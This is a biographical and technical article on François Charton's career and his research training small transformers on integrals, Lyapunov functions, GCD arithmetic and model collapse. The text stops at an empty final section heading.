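# François Charton: career and research on mathematics with transformers

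## Education, career in industry and arrival at Meta

François Charton is a French researcher who uses neural networks to solve mathematical problems. He trained as a statistician and spent most of his career in media, advertising and software before joining Facebook's artificial intelligence laboratory in 2019. There he was among the first to train transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, on mathematics instead of human language. He first worked on integrals and differential equations, and later on arithmetic, cryptography, particle physics and the search for counterexamples to conjectures. In 2025 he left for Axiom Math, a startup that builds AI for mathematics, where he leads the discovery team.

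### Statistics, then industry

According to his web page, Charton graduated from École Polytechnique in 1987 and from ENSAE in 1990, with a major in statistics. École Polytechnique is a state engineering school near Paris that selects students by competitive examination and teaches a broad curriculum heavy in mathematics and physics. ENSAE, the École Nationale de la Statistique et de l'Administration Économique, trains statisticians and economists. As of 2026, both belong to the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, as does École des Ponts, where Charton later took up a second affiliation.

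He has cited this background as a reason for the direction his research took. "We both majored in math and statistics," he said of himself and his first co-author, Guillaume Lample, in Quanta Magazine's 2020 article *Symbolic Mathematics Finally Yields to Neural Networks*. "Math was our original language." His later work also draws on statistics, and much of it concerns how often each kind of example appears in a model's training data.

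There is little public record of the nearly thirty years in between. Charton's page mentions "a career in media, advertising and software development" but names no employer. His biography in *Speakers & Panelists*, the speaker list for MATH-AI, a 2022 workshop on AI and mathematics, describes him as founder and chief executive of Carthage and a former "visiting entrepreneur at Facebook AI". It gives no dates for either post and doesn't describe Carthage's business, so the company could belong to any of the three fields.

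Charton joined Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021, in 2019, according to the notice for his seminar *Problem solving as a translation task* at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It is unclear from the published biographies whether his time as a visiting entrepreneur came before that year or was how he first joined. He was soon doing research, and Lample and Charton (2019) released their first results in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* on 2 December 2019, twenty-nine years after he left ENSAE.

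### A research engineer at FAIR

Charton joined FAIR, then short for Facebook AI Research. Facebook (2015) announced the laboratory's Paris branch in June of that year, as a third site alongside Menlo Park and New York, to do long-term work on images, language and speech. FAIR worked much like a university department. Its staff published their papers and released their software, according to *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a study by the consultancy Asterès that Meta paid for. This openness suited Charton's projects, which depended on outside mathematicians and physicists who needed to publish. It is also why so much of his work from these years can be traced in detail.

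Charton's title was research engineer, which industrial laboratories usually distinguish from research scientist. A scientist, who usually has a doctorate, is responsible for the research questions and findings, while an engineer writes the software, trains the models and keeps large experiments running. Meta's advertisement for a *Visiting Senior Research Scientist* at FAIR in Paris asks for people "passionate about producing new science". In practice the distinction is loose. When Asterès counted the 123 people who had passed through FAIR Paris since 2015, it grouped scientists and engineers together as 59 researchers. The other 64 were doctoral students.

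Charton's job title reveals little about his work, since he was sole author of several papers and plainly chose many of his own questions. Meta's advertisement for a *Postdoctoral Researcher* in Paris to work on AI for mathematics is a better guide to the daily job. It does not name Charton, but it describes the kind of work he was doing. The researcher would talk with academic collaborators, translate their open problems into tasks for language models, design and run the experiments, and maintain the shared code. Meta asked for a doctorate in mathematics or theoretical physics, or equivalent practical experience.

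Charton was still working towards a doctorate in 2024. In November of that year CERMICS, the applied mathematics and scientific computing laboratory of École des Ponts, described him as "research engineer at Meta and PhD student at CERMICS" in *An AI method by François Charton that resolves a 30-year conjecture*, a short news item about one of his papers. His slides *Symbolic Machine Learning in Physics* also list both Meta and École des Ponts as his affiliations. At FAIR Paris, the doctorate usually came before a staff job. Doctoral students arrived on CIFRE contracts, a French scheme under which a company employs a student for the three years of a thesis, and some stayed on as staff.

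There is no public sign that he has defended the thesis. The online bibliography *François Charton* lists at least 45 papers dated 2020 to 2025 but no doctoral thesis, although it has a category for them. This is weak evidence, because computer science bibliographies omit many French theses.

| Date | Post or qualification |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Graduates from École Polytechnique |
| 1990 | Graduates from ENSAE, major in statistics |
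| Between 1990 and 2019 | Career in media, advertising and software development |
| Undated | Founder and chief executive of Carthage |
| Undated | Visiting entrepreneur at Facebook AI |
| 2019 | Joins Facebook, later Meta; research engineer at FAIR |
| November 2024 | PhD student at CERMICS, École des Ponts, alongside the post at Meta |
| 2025 | Moves to Axiom Math |

### Alone and with academics

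Charton wrote some of his best-known papers alone, including one on linear algebra in 2022 and one on the greatest common divisor in 2024. These were studies of the transformer itself, and he could set them up without help because the mathematics is elementary and a computer can generate as many solved examples as needed.

Research problems required someone who knew which ones were worth solving and what would count as progress, so Charton worked with specialists. The mathematician Amaury Hayat was one of the first, and the two gave a joint talk on learning mathematics from examples in July 2020, at UC Santa Cruz's *AAII Seminar* (2020). With Kristin Lauter, Emily Wenger and others, Charton tested whether transformers could break lattice-based encryption schemes, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. He worked on combinatorics with Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson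 and Adam Wagner. He has also published outside mathematics, on the translation of computer code, the chemistry of metabolic networks and social influence on Instagram.

Charton worked with the physicists Lance Dixon, Matthias Wilhelm, Kyle Cranmer and others to translate a problem in particle physics into a task for a language model. The physicists wanted to calculate how three gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, interact with a Higgs boson. In the simplified theory they were using, the answer is a very long sum of terms such as 16 aabddd, each made of a whole number followed by a string built from six letters. Known symmetries constrain the numbers, but finding all of them means solving an enormous system of equations in integers, and each further level of precision makes the strings longer and the sum much larger. The model received the letters of a term, such as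 a, a, b, d, d, d, and had to write the number in front, in this case 16, with no information about the physics.

By 2024 Charton was organising meetings between mathematicians and machine-learning researchers. In May he ran a programme called "Maths for and by large language models" with Michael Douglas of Harvard and Yiannis Vlassopoulos at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), a research institute for mathematics and theoretical physics outside Paris. That autumn he and Douglas organised a longer programme on mathematics and machine learning at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA), with Williamson, Michael Freedman and Fabian Ruehle. He also had engagements that year at CERN, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen and the Collège de France. This was an unusual schedule for someone with five years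 in research, and it suggests that few people could then talk to both groups.

### Tokens, training and testing

A transformer takes in one sequence of tokens and produces another. A token is a single symbol, such as a digit, an operator, or a word or part of a word. Researchers at Google introduced transformers in 2017 to translate between human languages. In the slides for *Problem solving as a translation task*, Charton applies them to mathematics by treating a problem as a sentence in one language and its solution as a sentence in another. His first example is 7+9 → 16, where the problem has three tokens (7, + and 9) and the solution has two (1 and 6).

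The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers. Successive layers of the network then mix these lists, so that the list for the 7 comes to depend on the + and the 9 beside it. The model produces the answer one token at a time. For the first position, it computes a probability for every symbol in its vocabulary, and in the simplest procedure the most probable one, say 1, becomes the first token. Given that 1, it computes new probabilities for the second position, and it continues until the most probable token is a marker that ends the answer. No one programs in the rule for addition. The input contains no information that the symbol 7 stands for a quantity, or that the quantity is smaller than 9.

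Whatever connects 7+9 with 16 has to come from training. A new model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, are random, and so are its answers. The training program presents a problem together with its correct solution and computes a loss, which measures how improbable the model made that solution. Leaving aside the end marker, the loss for this example is

loss = −ln p(1 | 7+9) − ln p(6 | 7+9, 1)

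where the first p is the probability the model gave to 1 as the opening token, and the second is the probability it gave to 6 once the 1 was in place. If both are 0.1, the loss is about 4.6. If both are 0.9, it is about 0.2. The program changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then moves on to further examples, often many millions of them.

A model that has seen 7+9 → 16 a thousand times may have memorised it, and there are only a hundred sums of two single digits to memorise. Researchers therefore keep some problems out of the training set and use them as a test set. This test is more informative when the range of possible problems is larger. Two whole numbers between one and a million can form a trillion ordered pairs, and any practical training set contains only a tiny fraction of them, so a model that answers unseen pairs correctly must have learned some regularity,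 though not necessarily the rule a mathematician would use. In the gluon project, the researchers trained a model on a million twelve-letter terms, about a fifth of all such terms with a nonzero number. The model gave the right number for 98% of 100,000 terms outside the training set.

Charton lists among the method's limitations that high scores of this kind measure performance on problems that resemble the training examples, since training and test problems normally come from the same generator. The training distribution, which is how often each kind of example appears in the data, can be lopsided in ways that are easy to overlook. If a program picks whole numbers evenly between one and a million, nine in ten will have six digits, and the model will almost never see a sum as simple as 7+9.

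Most of the models Charton trained at Meta were small, and each learned a single task from scratch. The network he describes for integrals has six layers for reading the problem and six for writing the solution, and represents each token by 256 numbers, which gives it roughly ten million weights. For the greatest common divisor, a single layer and 64 numbers per token were enough. A large language model (LLM) such as the one behind ChatGPT is also a transformer, but its developers first train it on an enormous body of text and then adapt it to particular uses. In his Collège de France seminar slides, *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle modéliser le langage mathématique?*, Charton (2023) put that body of text at 500 billion words for ChatGPT. Such text includes sums like 7+9 from countless schoolbooks and web pages, along with explanations of how to add. A small model trained only on sums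 could not read a question about them in English.

In exchange, the small model gives the experimenter control. The experimenter makes all of the data, knows the right answer to every problem, and can change one thing at a time to see where the errors occur. Charton told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that because people understand how mathematics works, it could help them find out how neural networks work. He named both of his aims in the title of a talk at New York University, *Transformers for Maths, and Maths for Transformers* (2023). His former laboratory has since moved towards larger models. Meta advertised a post in Paris, *Research Scientist, AI, Formal and informal Reasoning* (2026), for someone to improve the reasoning of LLMs, partly through mathematics.

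The small models need a large number of solved problems for training. Sums are easy to generate by the million, but solved integrals are harder, so Charton and Lample had to find a way to generate them before they could train a model.

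## Solving mathematical problems by translation

Integrating a function means finding another function whose derivative is the original. Differentiation, the reverse operation, is easy because a short set of rules covers every formula built from ordinary functions, and a program can apply them almost instantly. Integration has no comparable set of rules. Students learn techniques that may or may not work on a given problem, and a full description of the Risch algorithm, on which modern integration software is based, runs to more than 100 pages. Some simple functions, such as e^(x²), have no integral that can be written in terms of ordinary functions. Lample and Charton took advantage of this difference by having a computer differentiate millions of functions, then training a transformer to recover the original functions from their derivatives.

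Guillaume Lample was then a researcher at FAIR in Paris. He had previously worked on machine translation, which may explain why he and Charton treated integration as a translation problem. He wrote several more papers with Charton and then turned to large language models. In 2023 he co-authored the paper on LLaMA, Meta's language model, and left to co-found Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops LLMs, where he became chief scientist. Charton continued to train small models on single problems.

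### From formula to tokens

A transformer reads a sequence, but a formula has a branching structure. In 2 + 3 × (5 + 2), the first + joins the 2 to everything on its right, the × joins the 3 to the bracket, and the last + joins the 5 to the 2. Drawn as a tree, the formula has operators where the branches divide and numbers or variables at the tips. The program turns the tree into a sequence by writing each operator before the things it acts on:

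+ 2 × 3 + 5 2

This is prefix notation, also known as Polish notation. It needs no brackets because every operator takes a fixed number of arguments, so each sequence corresponds to only one tree.

Lample and Charton also needed random formulas. The obvious ways to generate random trees produce too many deep or lopsided ones, so they wrote an algorithm that makes every tree shape of a given size equally likely. The program then fills the tree with the four arithmetic operations, fifteen functions such as sin, log and exp, the variable x, and nonzero integers from −5 to 5. With up to fifteen operators and functions per formula, there are about 10^34 possibilities, so even a training set of tens of millions contains a negligible fraction of them.

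### Starting from the answer

The direct way to make an integration exercise is to generate a random function and compute its integral with existing software. Lample and Charton call this forward generation, and they used it with SymPy, a free program, to make 20 million pairs of functions and their integrals. The method is slow and yields only problems that SymPy can already solve.

Backward generation starts from the answer. Suppose the program picks F = x sin x. The product rule gives its derivative, sin x + x cos x. The program stores the derivative as the problem and F as the solution:

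problem: + sin x × x cos x
solution: × x sin x

During training, the model receives the seven tokens of the problem and must produce the four tokens of the solution. The solution used for training is certain to be correct, even though no one integrated anything to get it. Lample and Charton made 40 million pairs of problems and solutions this way.

The weakness of the method is that it rarely produces a short problem with a long answer. The integral of x³ sin x, a standard textbook exercise, contains fifteen operators and functions, and a random generator will almost never hit on it. A third generator therefore uses integration by parts, the rule that

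∫ F g = F G − ∫ f G

where f and g are the derivatives of F and G. Take F = x and G = sin x, so that f = 1 and g = cos x. If the collection already contains the integral of sin x, which is −cos x, the rule gives the integral of x cos x as x sin x + cos x. The program adds this new pair to the collection and can use it to find others. This generator supplied another 20 million pairs.

Differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its derivatives, needed a cleverer version of the same idea. The program picks a solution containing a free constant c, say y = x log(c/x), and solves for the constant, which gives c = x e^(y/x). Since c does not change with x, the derivative of the right-hand side must be zero. This condition simplifies to the equation xy′ − y + x = 0, whose solution is the function the program started with.

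The model had six layers and represented each token by 512 numbers, twice as many as the network in Charton's slides. Larger versions did no better. For each test problem, the model gave either one answer or a ranked list of up to fifty found by beam search, which keeps several promising sequences at each step instead of choosing only the most likely token. SymPy then checked the candidates. For an integral, it differentiated each one and tested whether the result equalled the original function. A problem counted as solved if any candidate passed.

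### The comparison with Mathematica

Each test set held 5,000 problems that the model had not seen, made by the same generators as its training data.

| Test problems | Solved with one answer | Solved with fifty answers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrals, forward generation | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Integrals, backward generation | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Integrals, integration by parts | 96.8% | 99.5% |
| First-order differential equations | 77.6% | 94.0% |
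| Second-order differential equations | 43.0% | 81.2% |

The model drew attention for how it compared with commercial mathematics software on 500 problems of each kind. Mathematica solved 84.0% of the integrals with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. The transformer solved 98.4% with a single answer, usually in under a second. Raising Mathematica's limit to three minutes increased its score only to 84.6%. Mathematica solved 61.6% of the second-order equations, while the model solved 40.8% with a single answer, 73.2% with ten and 81.0% with fifty.

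All 500 integrals came from the backward generator. Lample and Charton left out forward problems because the forward generator kept only problems that existing software had solved. A model trained only on backward problems solved 27.5% of forward ones, even with fifty attempts at each, and failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin x. A model trained only on forward problems solved 17.2% of backward ones. Lample and Charton attributed these low scores to differences in length. Backward problems averaged 70 tokens and their solutions 21, while forward problems averaged 19 and their solutions 50, so a model trained on backward data had learned that integration makes formulas shorter. Training on all three kinds of data raised the score on forward problems to 94.3%.

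### Davis's critique and the brittleness tests

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied within the month in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (Davis, 2019). He called the result impressive but thought the claim to have outperformed Mathematica was "very much overstated". His main objection was to the test set. Differentiating a nested formula makes it much longer. For example, the derivative of sin(sin(sin(sin x))) is a product of four cosines, three of which contain nested sines. The 500 integrals were therefore mostly very long expressions with short answers, a kind of problem that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to care about. On differential equations, Mathematica was also searching a larger space, because it can express solutions with special functions that were absent from the transformer's training data.

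This objection holds, and the low scores across generators support it. Six months later, Charton, Hayat and Lample (2020) used narrower wording in *Learning advanced mathematical computations from examples*, describing the win over Mathematica as one on "a particular subset of equations". The margin has also varied between comparisons. In Kubota and colleagues' *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021), Mathematica solved 98.30% of the problems and a combination of eight neural models solved 99.79%.

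Davis also pointed out that the system did not simplify a problem before attempting it. The function sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) always equals 1, so its integral is x, but Charton confirmed to him that the model would have failed on examples like this. Davis thought this would be easy to fix by adding a simplifier and some deliberately complicated training examples.

Davis's point about unsolvable problems is harder to dismiss. A small change to a backward problem almost always produces a function with no elementary integral, and the transformer will output an answer anyway, whereas Mathematica would return no answer or run out of time. In *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), he treated this as a general fault of AI systems, which mostly produce an output whatever the input. Checking answers by differentiation is a partial remedy because it can catch wrong ones before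 anyone relies on them. But it requires software that can tell whether two very long expressions are equal, and a failed check doesn't show whether an elementary integral exists.

Later work raised doubts about the high scores. Barket and colleagues, in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023), questioned whether the training and test sets were independent. Shafiq, England and Zaidi report in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) that up to 74% of the test expressions differ from a training example only by a constant or a sign. These near-duplicates would matter less if the model had learned rules that work for any constant.

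Lample and Charton's model often failed on problems close to ones it could solve. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the released version that had been trained on all three kinds of data. It integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly but not 17 cos(83x), although both require only dividing the first number by the second and changing cos to sin. On a thousand such cosine problems, with numbers up to 100, its first answer was wrong 28.2% of the time.

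The model had more trouble with sums. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a system that can integrate two functions separately should be able to integrate their sum. The model integrated x^209 and x^764 but failed on x^209 + x^764. On sums of two powers or roots of x that it could integrate individually, its first answer was wrong 84.9% of the time, and on sums of four it was wrong in nearly every case. Welleck and colleagues also tested sums of problems from the original validation set, where the failure rate was 15.0% for pairs and 79.2% for groups of four. On formulas with 35 operators, more than twice the training limit, the model's first answer was wrong 59.2% of the time.

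A longer list of candidates helped only partly. When the model failed on forward validation problems, it had usually given the correct solution a lower probability than its wrong answer, so a more thorough search would not have helped. Mixing the generators had fixed the weakness that Lample and Charton found, but not this one. Their test sets could not have revealed it, because random formulas seldom repeat a problem with only the numbers changed.

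In the linear algebra paper described below, Charton cites Welleck and colleagues on poor performance outside the training distribution, which he calls "a known limitation of transformers in mathematics". He also found that errors are not always arbitrary. For *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), he trained models to decompose symmetric matrices (a type of square grid of numbers) into their eigenvalues, the amounts by which a matrix stretches space, and eigenvectors, the directions in which it does so. A half-trained model got the whole decomposition right only 70% of the time, but its eigenvalues were within 1% of the true values in 99.6% of cases.

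Transformers that compute integrals directly did not replace conventional algebra programs. Shafiq and colleagues find that most research now uses machine learning to guide these programs, for example by choosing which integration method to try first. The program's answers are still exact even when the choice is poor.

### Other problems, same method

Backward generation is useful only when problems are hard to solve and easy to create. For other problems, Charton could compute the answers directly. In their 2020 paper, Charton, Lample and Hayat used standard software to determine whether systems of two to six differential equations were locally stable, meaning that a small disturbance dies away. A transformer trained on these examples correctly classified 96.4% of new systems, compared with 50% for guessing and 60.6% for a simple text classifier. The usual calculation involves derivatives,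 a matrix and its eigenvalues, none of which the model had been given.

Charton (2021) moved from symbolic to numerical problems in *Linear algebra with transformers*. He trained models on nine matrix problems, from addition to inversion, and they reached over 90% accuracy on all of them, counting an answer as correct if it fell within a few per cent of the true value. He did not propose the models as a replacement for numerical software, which is faster and more accurate. The more lasting finding was that models trained on matrices whose eigenvalues followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, also worked on matrices of other kinds. Models trained on ordinary random matrices did not transfer in the same way, so a well-chosen training distribution could overcome some of the weakness that Welleck and colleagues had found.

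With Stéphane d'Ascoli, Pierre-Alexandre Kamienny and Lample, Charton worked on symbolic regression, the task of recovering a formula from a set of data points. Here too the examples take almost no effort to make. A program generates a random formula and computes its value at various points, and the model has to recover the formula from those values. The gluon project and the lattice cryptography papers with Kristin Lauter's group belong to the same line of work.

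Each new problem required much the same code, and writing it was an obstacle for mathematicians with no training in machine learning. Charton released a general version of this code as *Int2Int* (2025), an open-source program with a user manual, mainly for number theory and other problems about whole numbers. The user supplies examples and a way of writing them as tokens, and the software trains and tests the transformer.

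### Lyapunov functions

In all these projects, other methods could already solve at least some of the problems. In 2024, Charton, Hayat and Alberto Alfarano of FAIR worked on a problem for which no general method exists.

A dynamical system is a set of equations for how quantities change over time, such as the positions of planets or the spread of an epidemic. An equilibrium is a state in which nothing changes, and it is stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close for ever. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without solving the equations. Write the system as dz/dt = f(z), where z stands for all the variables together and the equilibrium is at zero. The system is stable if there is a function V such that

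- V(0) = 0, and V(z) > 0 everywhere else
- V(z) grows without limit as z moves away from zero
- ∇V(z) · f(z) ≤ 0

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so the last condition means that V never increases as the system moves. V is like height in a bowl, where a state that starts near the bottom and can never climb stays near the bottom.

Mathematicians have since proved that large classes of stable systems must have a Lyapunov function, but the proofs don't show how to find it. When the equations are polynomials, software can look for a V that is a sum of squares of polynomials, which cannot be negative. The computation becomes too heavy beyond a few variables, and some stable polynomial systems have no V of this form. Forward generation is of little use here because most random systems are unstable, no general test identifies the stable ones, and no one could find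 a Lyapunov function for most of those.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, started from V instead. Take two variables, x and y, and V = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y). The simplest system that never climbs goes straight downhill: dx/dt = −2x and dy/dt = −2y. Its right-hand sides are just the gradient with the sign changed, so finding V again would be an ordinary integration exercise. To make the problem harder, the program multiplies components by random squares, which cannot turn a downhill movement into an uphill one. Multiplying the first by x² gives −2x³. It then adds a random movement at right angles to the gradient, such as (−3y, 3x), which carries the state around the bowl at constant height. The result is

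dx/dt = −2x³ − 3y
dy/dt = 3x − 2y

For this system, ∇V · f = 2x(−2x³ − 3y) + 2y(3x − 2y) = −4x⁴ − 4y², which is never positive. The system serves as the problem, with V as its solution. A final simplification removes traces of the construction that would let the model read off the answer.

The team generated a million polynomial systems of two to five equations. A model trained on them found a valid Lyapunov function at the first attempt for 99% of unseen systems from the same generator. On forward-generated systems, which the sum-of-squares software had solved, it found one for 73% with fifty attempts, compared with 27.5% for the 2019 integration model in the equivalent test. Adding only 300 forward examples of an easier, related problem to the training set raised the 73% to 83%.

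To compare their models fairly with existing tools, Alfarano and colleagues generated random systems, discarded the obviously unstable ones, and tested both on the rest.

| Random systems | Sum-of-squares solver | Best earlier neural tool | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 1.1% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Polynomial, 2 to 5 equations | 0.7% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | cannot be used | 3.5% | 12.7% |

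The scores look low because many of these systems probably have no Lyapunov function, though no one knows how many do. The transformer was also faster, taking about 14 seconds per polynomial system, including checking, while the solver took 935. Its lead over the neural tools is less meaningful because their designers built them to prove stability within a limited region. For non-polynomial systems, the strictest check available also covered only a chosen region around the equilibrium, so those results are less certain than the polynomial ones.

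In a small human comparison, 25 first-year master's students at École des Ponts, who were taking a course on the subject, each had 30 minutes to solve three polynomial systems. They solved seven of the 75 problems (9.33%). The model, which had fifty attempts per system, solved 84% of the full set from which the problems came. Existing software could solve every problem in the set. The test shows that the problems were hard for trained students, but it does not compare the model with research mathematicians.

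The team also added 1,000 of the model's own verified solutions to its training data, which raised its score on new random systems of two or three equations from 11.7% to 13.5%. Adding 5,000 did not raise this score further and made the model worse at the forward-generated problems.

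## Arithmetic as a test of what transformers learn

Charton's models for integrals and Lyapunov functions often gave correct answers, but their scores did not show how they reached them. The wrong answers were little help either, because an incorrect integral is usually a long formula with no obvious sign of where the mistake is. Whole-number arithmetic provides unlimited solved examples, and the errors can be sorted with simple number theory, such as by checking whether they all involve multiples of 3. In several papers from 2023 onward, Charton studied transformers using problems that a few lines of code could already solve.

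### The greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 12 and 18 is 6. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the GCD of pairs of numbers between one and a million. He repeated the experiment with the numbers written in different bases. Base 10, the everyday system, has ten digits, base 2 has only 0 and 1, and base 1000 has a thousand digits, each of which is a single token for the model.

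In base 10, the model gave the right answer for 84.7% of random pairs. This score overstates the model's ability, because 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1 and a model can score 61% by always answering 1, as the base-211 model did. Charton therefore ran a second test with about a thousand pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, and counted how many of these values each model could identify. The base-10 model identified 13 of the 100.

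Those 13 values were 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. For every pair, the model output the largest number on this list that divides both inputs. For 12 and 18, only 1 and 2 qualify, so the rule gives 2 instead of 6. In the test, the model did output 2 for pairs with a GCD of 6, and it output 5 for pairs with a GCD of 15.

Every number on the list is a product of 2s and 5s, the primes that divide 10. In base 10, divisibility by 2 or 5 depends only on a number's last digit, and divisibility by 4 or 25 only on its last two. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. The choice of base therefore mattered a lot. Base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, gave 38 correct values, and base 31, a prime, gave two. Model size hardly mattered. In base 30, a network with under 300,000 weights scored 93.3% on random pairs, and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

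With large bases and long training, models sometimes learned to recognise more GCDs. One base-1000 model identified 13 GCDs and then made no visible progress for about 30 million examples. Over the next few million, it learned to recognise a GCD of 3, then the multiples of 3, which brought its total to 22. Researchers call this kind of sudden late learning grokking. Charton compares the process to a sieve, in which each newly learned prime splits the existing groups of number pairs into multiples and non-multiples. This process is unlike Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, which finds the GCD by repeated division.

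Changing the training distribution had a larger effect. Numbers sampled uniformly are nearly all large, so Charton tried a log-uniform distribution, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. He then made large GCDs more common too, so that the frequency of a GCD k fell in proportion to 1/k instead of 1/k².

| Training distribution | GCDs identified, base 10 | GCDs identified, best base |
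|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 | 38 |
| Log-uniform numbers | 48 | 73 |
| Log-uniform numbers and GCDs | 65 | 91 |

The test pairs did not change, so practice on small numbers had made the models better at large ones.

Charton then made every GCD equally common in the training data, and the rule no longer held. The base-10 model still sorted pairs into the same groups, but the training data no longer favored the smallest GCD in each group. At one point the model predicted 1 for pairs whose GCD was 1, 3, 7 or 9. After another 300,000 examples it predicted 11 or 19 for the same pairs, and after 300,000 more it predicted 73. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%. A base-1000 model trained this way eventually identified 95 of the hundred values, but it was right on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, which are by far the most common.

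### Repeated examples

Charton continued this work on training data with Julia Kempe, a professor of computer science, mathematics and data science at New York University. According to her CV, Kempe was a quantitative researcher in finance from 2011 to 2019, directed the university's Center for Data Science from 2018 to 2023, and became a senior researcher at FAIR in Paris in June 2024. Her web page also lists a current post as director of research at AmiLabs.

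Developers of language models usually prefer fresh data to repeated data because they expect a model that sees the same example many times to memorise it instead of learning a general pattern. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) tested this by fixing the total number of training examples and varying how many were distinct. Tasks included computing the GCD and multiplication modulo 67, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the product by 67. For 12 × 18 = 216, the remainder is 15.

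| Distinct examples | GCDs identified, about 1 billion examples in total | Accuracy modulo 67, 600 million examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 1.6% |
| 5 million | 38 | 3.8% |
| 25 million | 62 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 60 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 37 | 5.4% |
| Unlimited | 27 | 3.0% |

Models with very few distinct examples overfit, meaning they kept improving on the training data while getting worse on new problems. But models that saw almost every example only once also did badly. On multiplication, all 30 answered 0 every time. Individual runs varied widely around the averages, and only 7 of the 25 models trained on 50 million examples learned the task completely. More training narrowed the gap a little. After two billion total examples, 5 of 19 models with 100 million distinct examples had learned to multiply, but none with unlimited data had.

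The third task was to compute the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices with a four-layer network, which had been too small to learn this in Charton's earlier work. No model trained on unlimited data learned the task, but four of the 30 trained on limited sets, where examples were repeated, reached 99% accuracy. Repetition can therefore sometimes make up for a smaller network.

Charton and Kempe also found that repeating a small part of the data was enough. They picked 50,000 GCD examples at random from a set of 100 million and drew a quarter of the training examples from them, so the model saw each one about 3,000 times and the others four or five times. These models identified 69 values after 600 million examples, more than the best models in the table. Choosing the repeated examples for their difficulty or variety brought little or no further gain. The method failed when each small batch of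 training examples came entirely from the repeated set or entirely from the rest.

A repeated example came up only about once in every 200,000 examples, and Charton and Kempe could not explain how the network came to treat it differently from a new one. Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues have since proposed a partial explanation in *The emergence of sparse attention*. A transformer often has to learn which few tokens of its input matter for the answer. In their account, this takes longer when sequences are longer or the data more varied, and repetition can speed it up.

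### Training on a model's own answers

Developers collect training data from the web, where text written by language models is now common. This has raised concern about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng et al., 2024), which Charton wrote with Kempe and three others, connected model collapse to scaling laws, the regular way a model's error falls as its training data grows.

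Their argument starts from data in which a few items are very common and many are rare. The item of rank i appears with a probability proportional to 1/i^β, where β is greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, and so do GCDs, with β = 2. A simple learner that memorises every item it sees and fails only on the others has an error of roughly T^−(1−1/β) after T examples. For β = 2, four times as much data halves the error.

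Suppose another model generates the training data. It is likely to leave out the rarest items, either because it never saw them or because the software that runs it discards improbable tokens. If only the k most common items remain, the error becomes approximately

error ≈ T^−(1−1/β) + k^−(β−1)

More data reduces the first term but not the second. With β = 2 and k = 100, the second term is about 0.01, and adding examples beyond roughly 10,000 helps little. If each new model trains on the previous model's output, the second term is added again at every generation.

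Dohmatob and colleagues used GCD models to test the effect of training on generated data. They trained a model on about 300 million correct examples, had it answer new pairs, and trained further models on those answers, including the wrong ones. In base 1000, the original model identified 22 GCD values. After a billion examples, models trained on its answers still identified only 22, while those trained on correct answers identified 33. In base 2023, the figures were 16 and 32. The generated data worked better early in training. After 60 million examples in base 1000, models trained on it identified 22 values, compared with 13 for those trained on correct answers, probably because the first model's answers contained none of the hard cases.

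Mixing correct data with the generated data allowed learning to resume after a delay. In base 2023, seven of ten models learned something new even when half of their data was generated, but they typically needed about twice as many examples as models trained only on correct data. When 73% was generated, none had learned anything new by the end of the experiment.

The researchers wrote that their work "signals the end of current neural scaling laws". Their follow-up, *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), supports a milder conclusion. They trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices from only 200,000 examples. Its first answer was within 1% of the true values 20.2% of the time. At least one of its fifty most probable answers was that accurate 60.4% of the time, but the model could not identify which. New models trained on ten million of its unchecked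 answers did worse than the original. When a program kept only the answers within 1% of the truth for training, accuracy nearly doubled.

The check does not have to be perfect. For a simplified problem with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that training succeeds as long as the share of wrong answers before checking is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the probability that the checker keeps a correct answer and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. A checker that keeps every correct answer and half of the wrong ones gives p* = 2/3, so the original model could be wrong almost two-thirds of the time. With no checking, the limit is one half. The Lyapunov team's gain from adding 1,000 of its model's own solutions fits this result, since software had verified each of them.

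"Collapse" also covers outcomes of very different severity. In the GCD experiment, the later models stopped improving but kept what the first model had learned. *Context Collapse* (2026), which includes a survey of research on the subject, uses the term for a decline over generations that leaves a model practically useless. It concludes that developers can avoid this decline by accumulating data carefully, but that generated data still makes it harder to improve models by adding more examples.

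### Long Collatz steps

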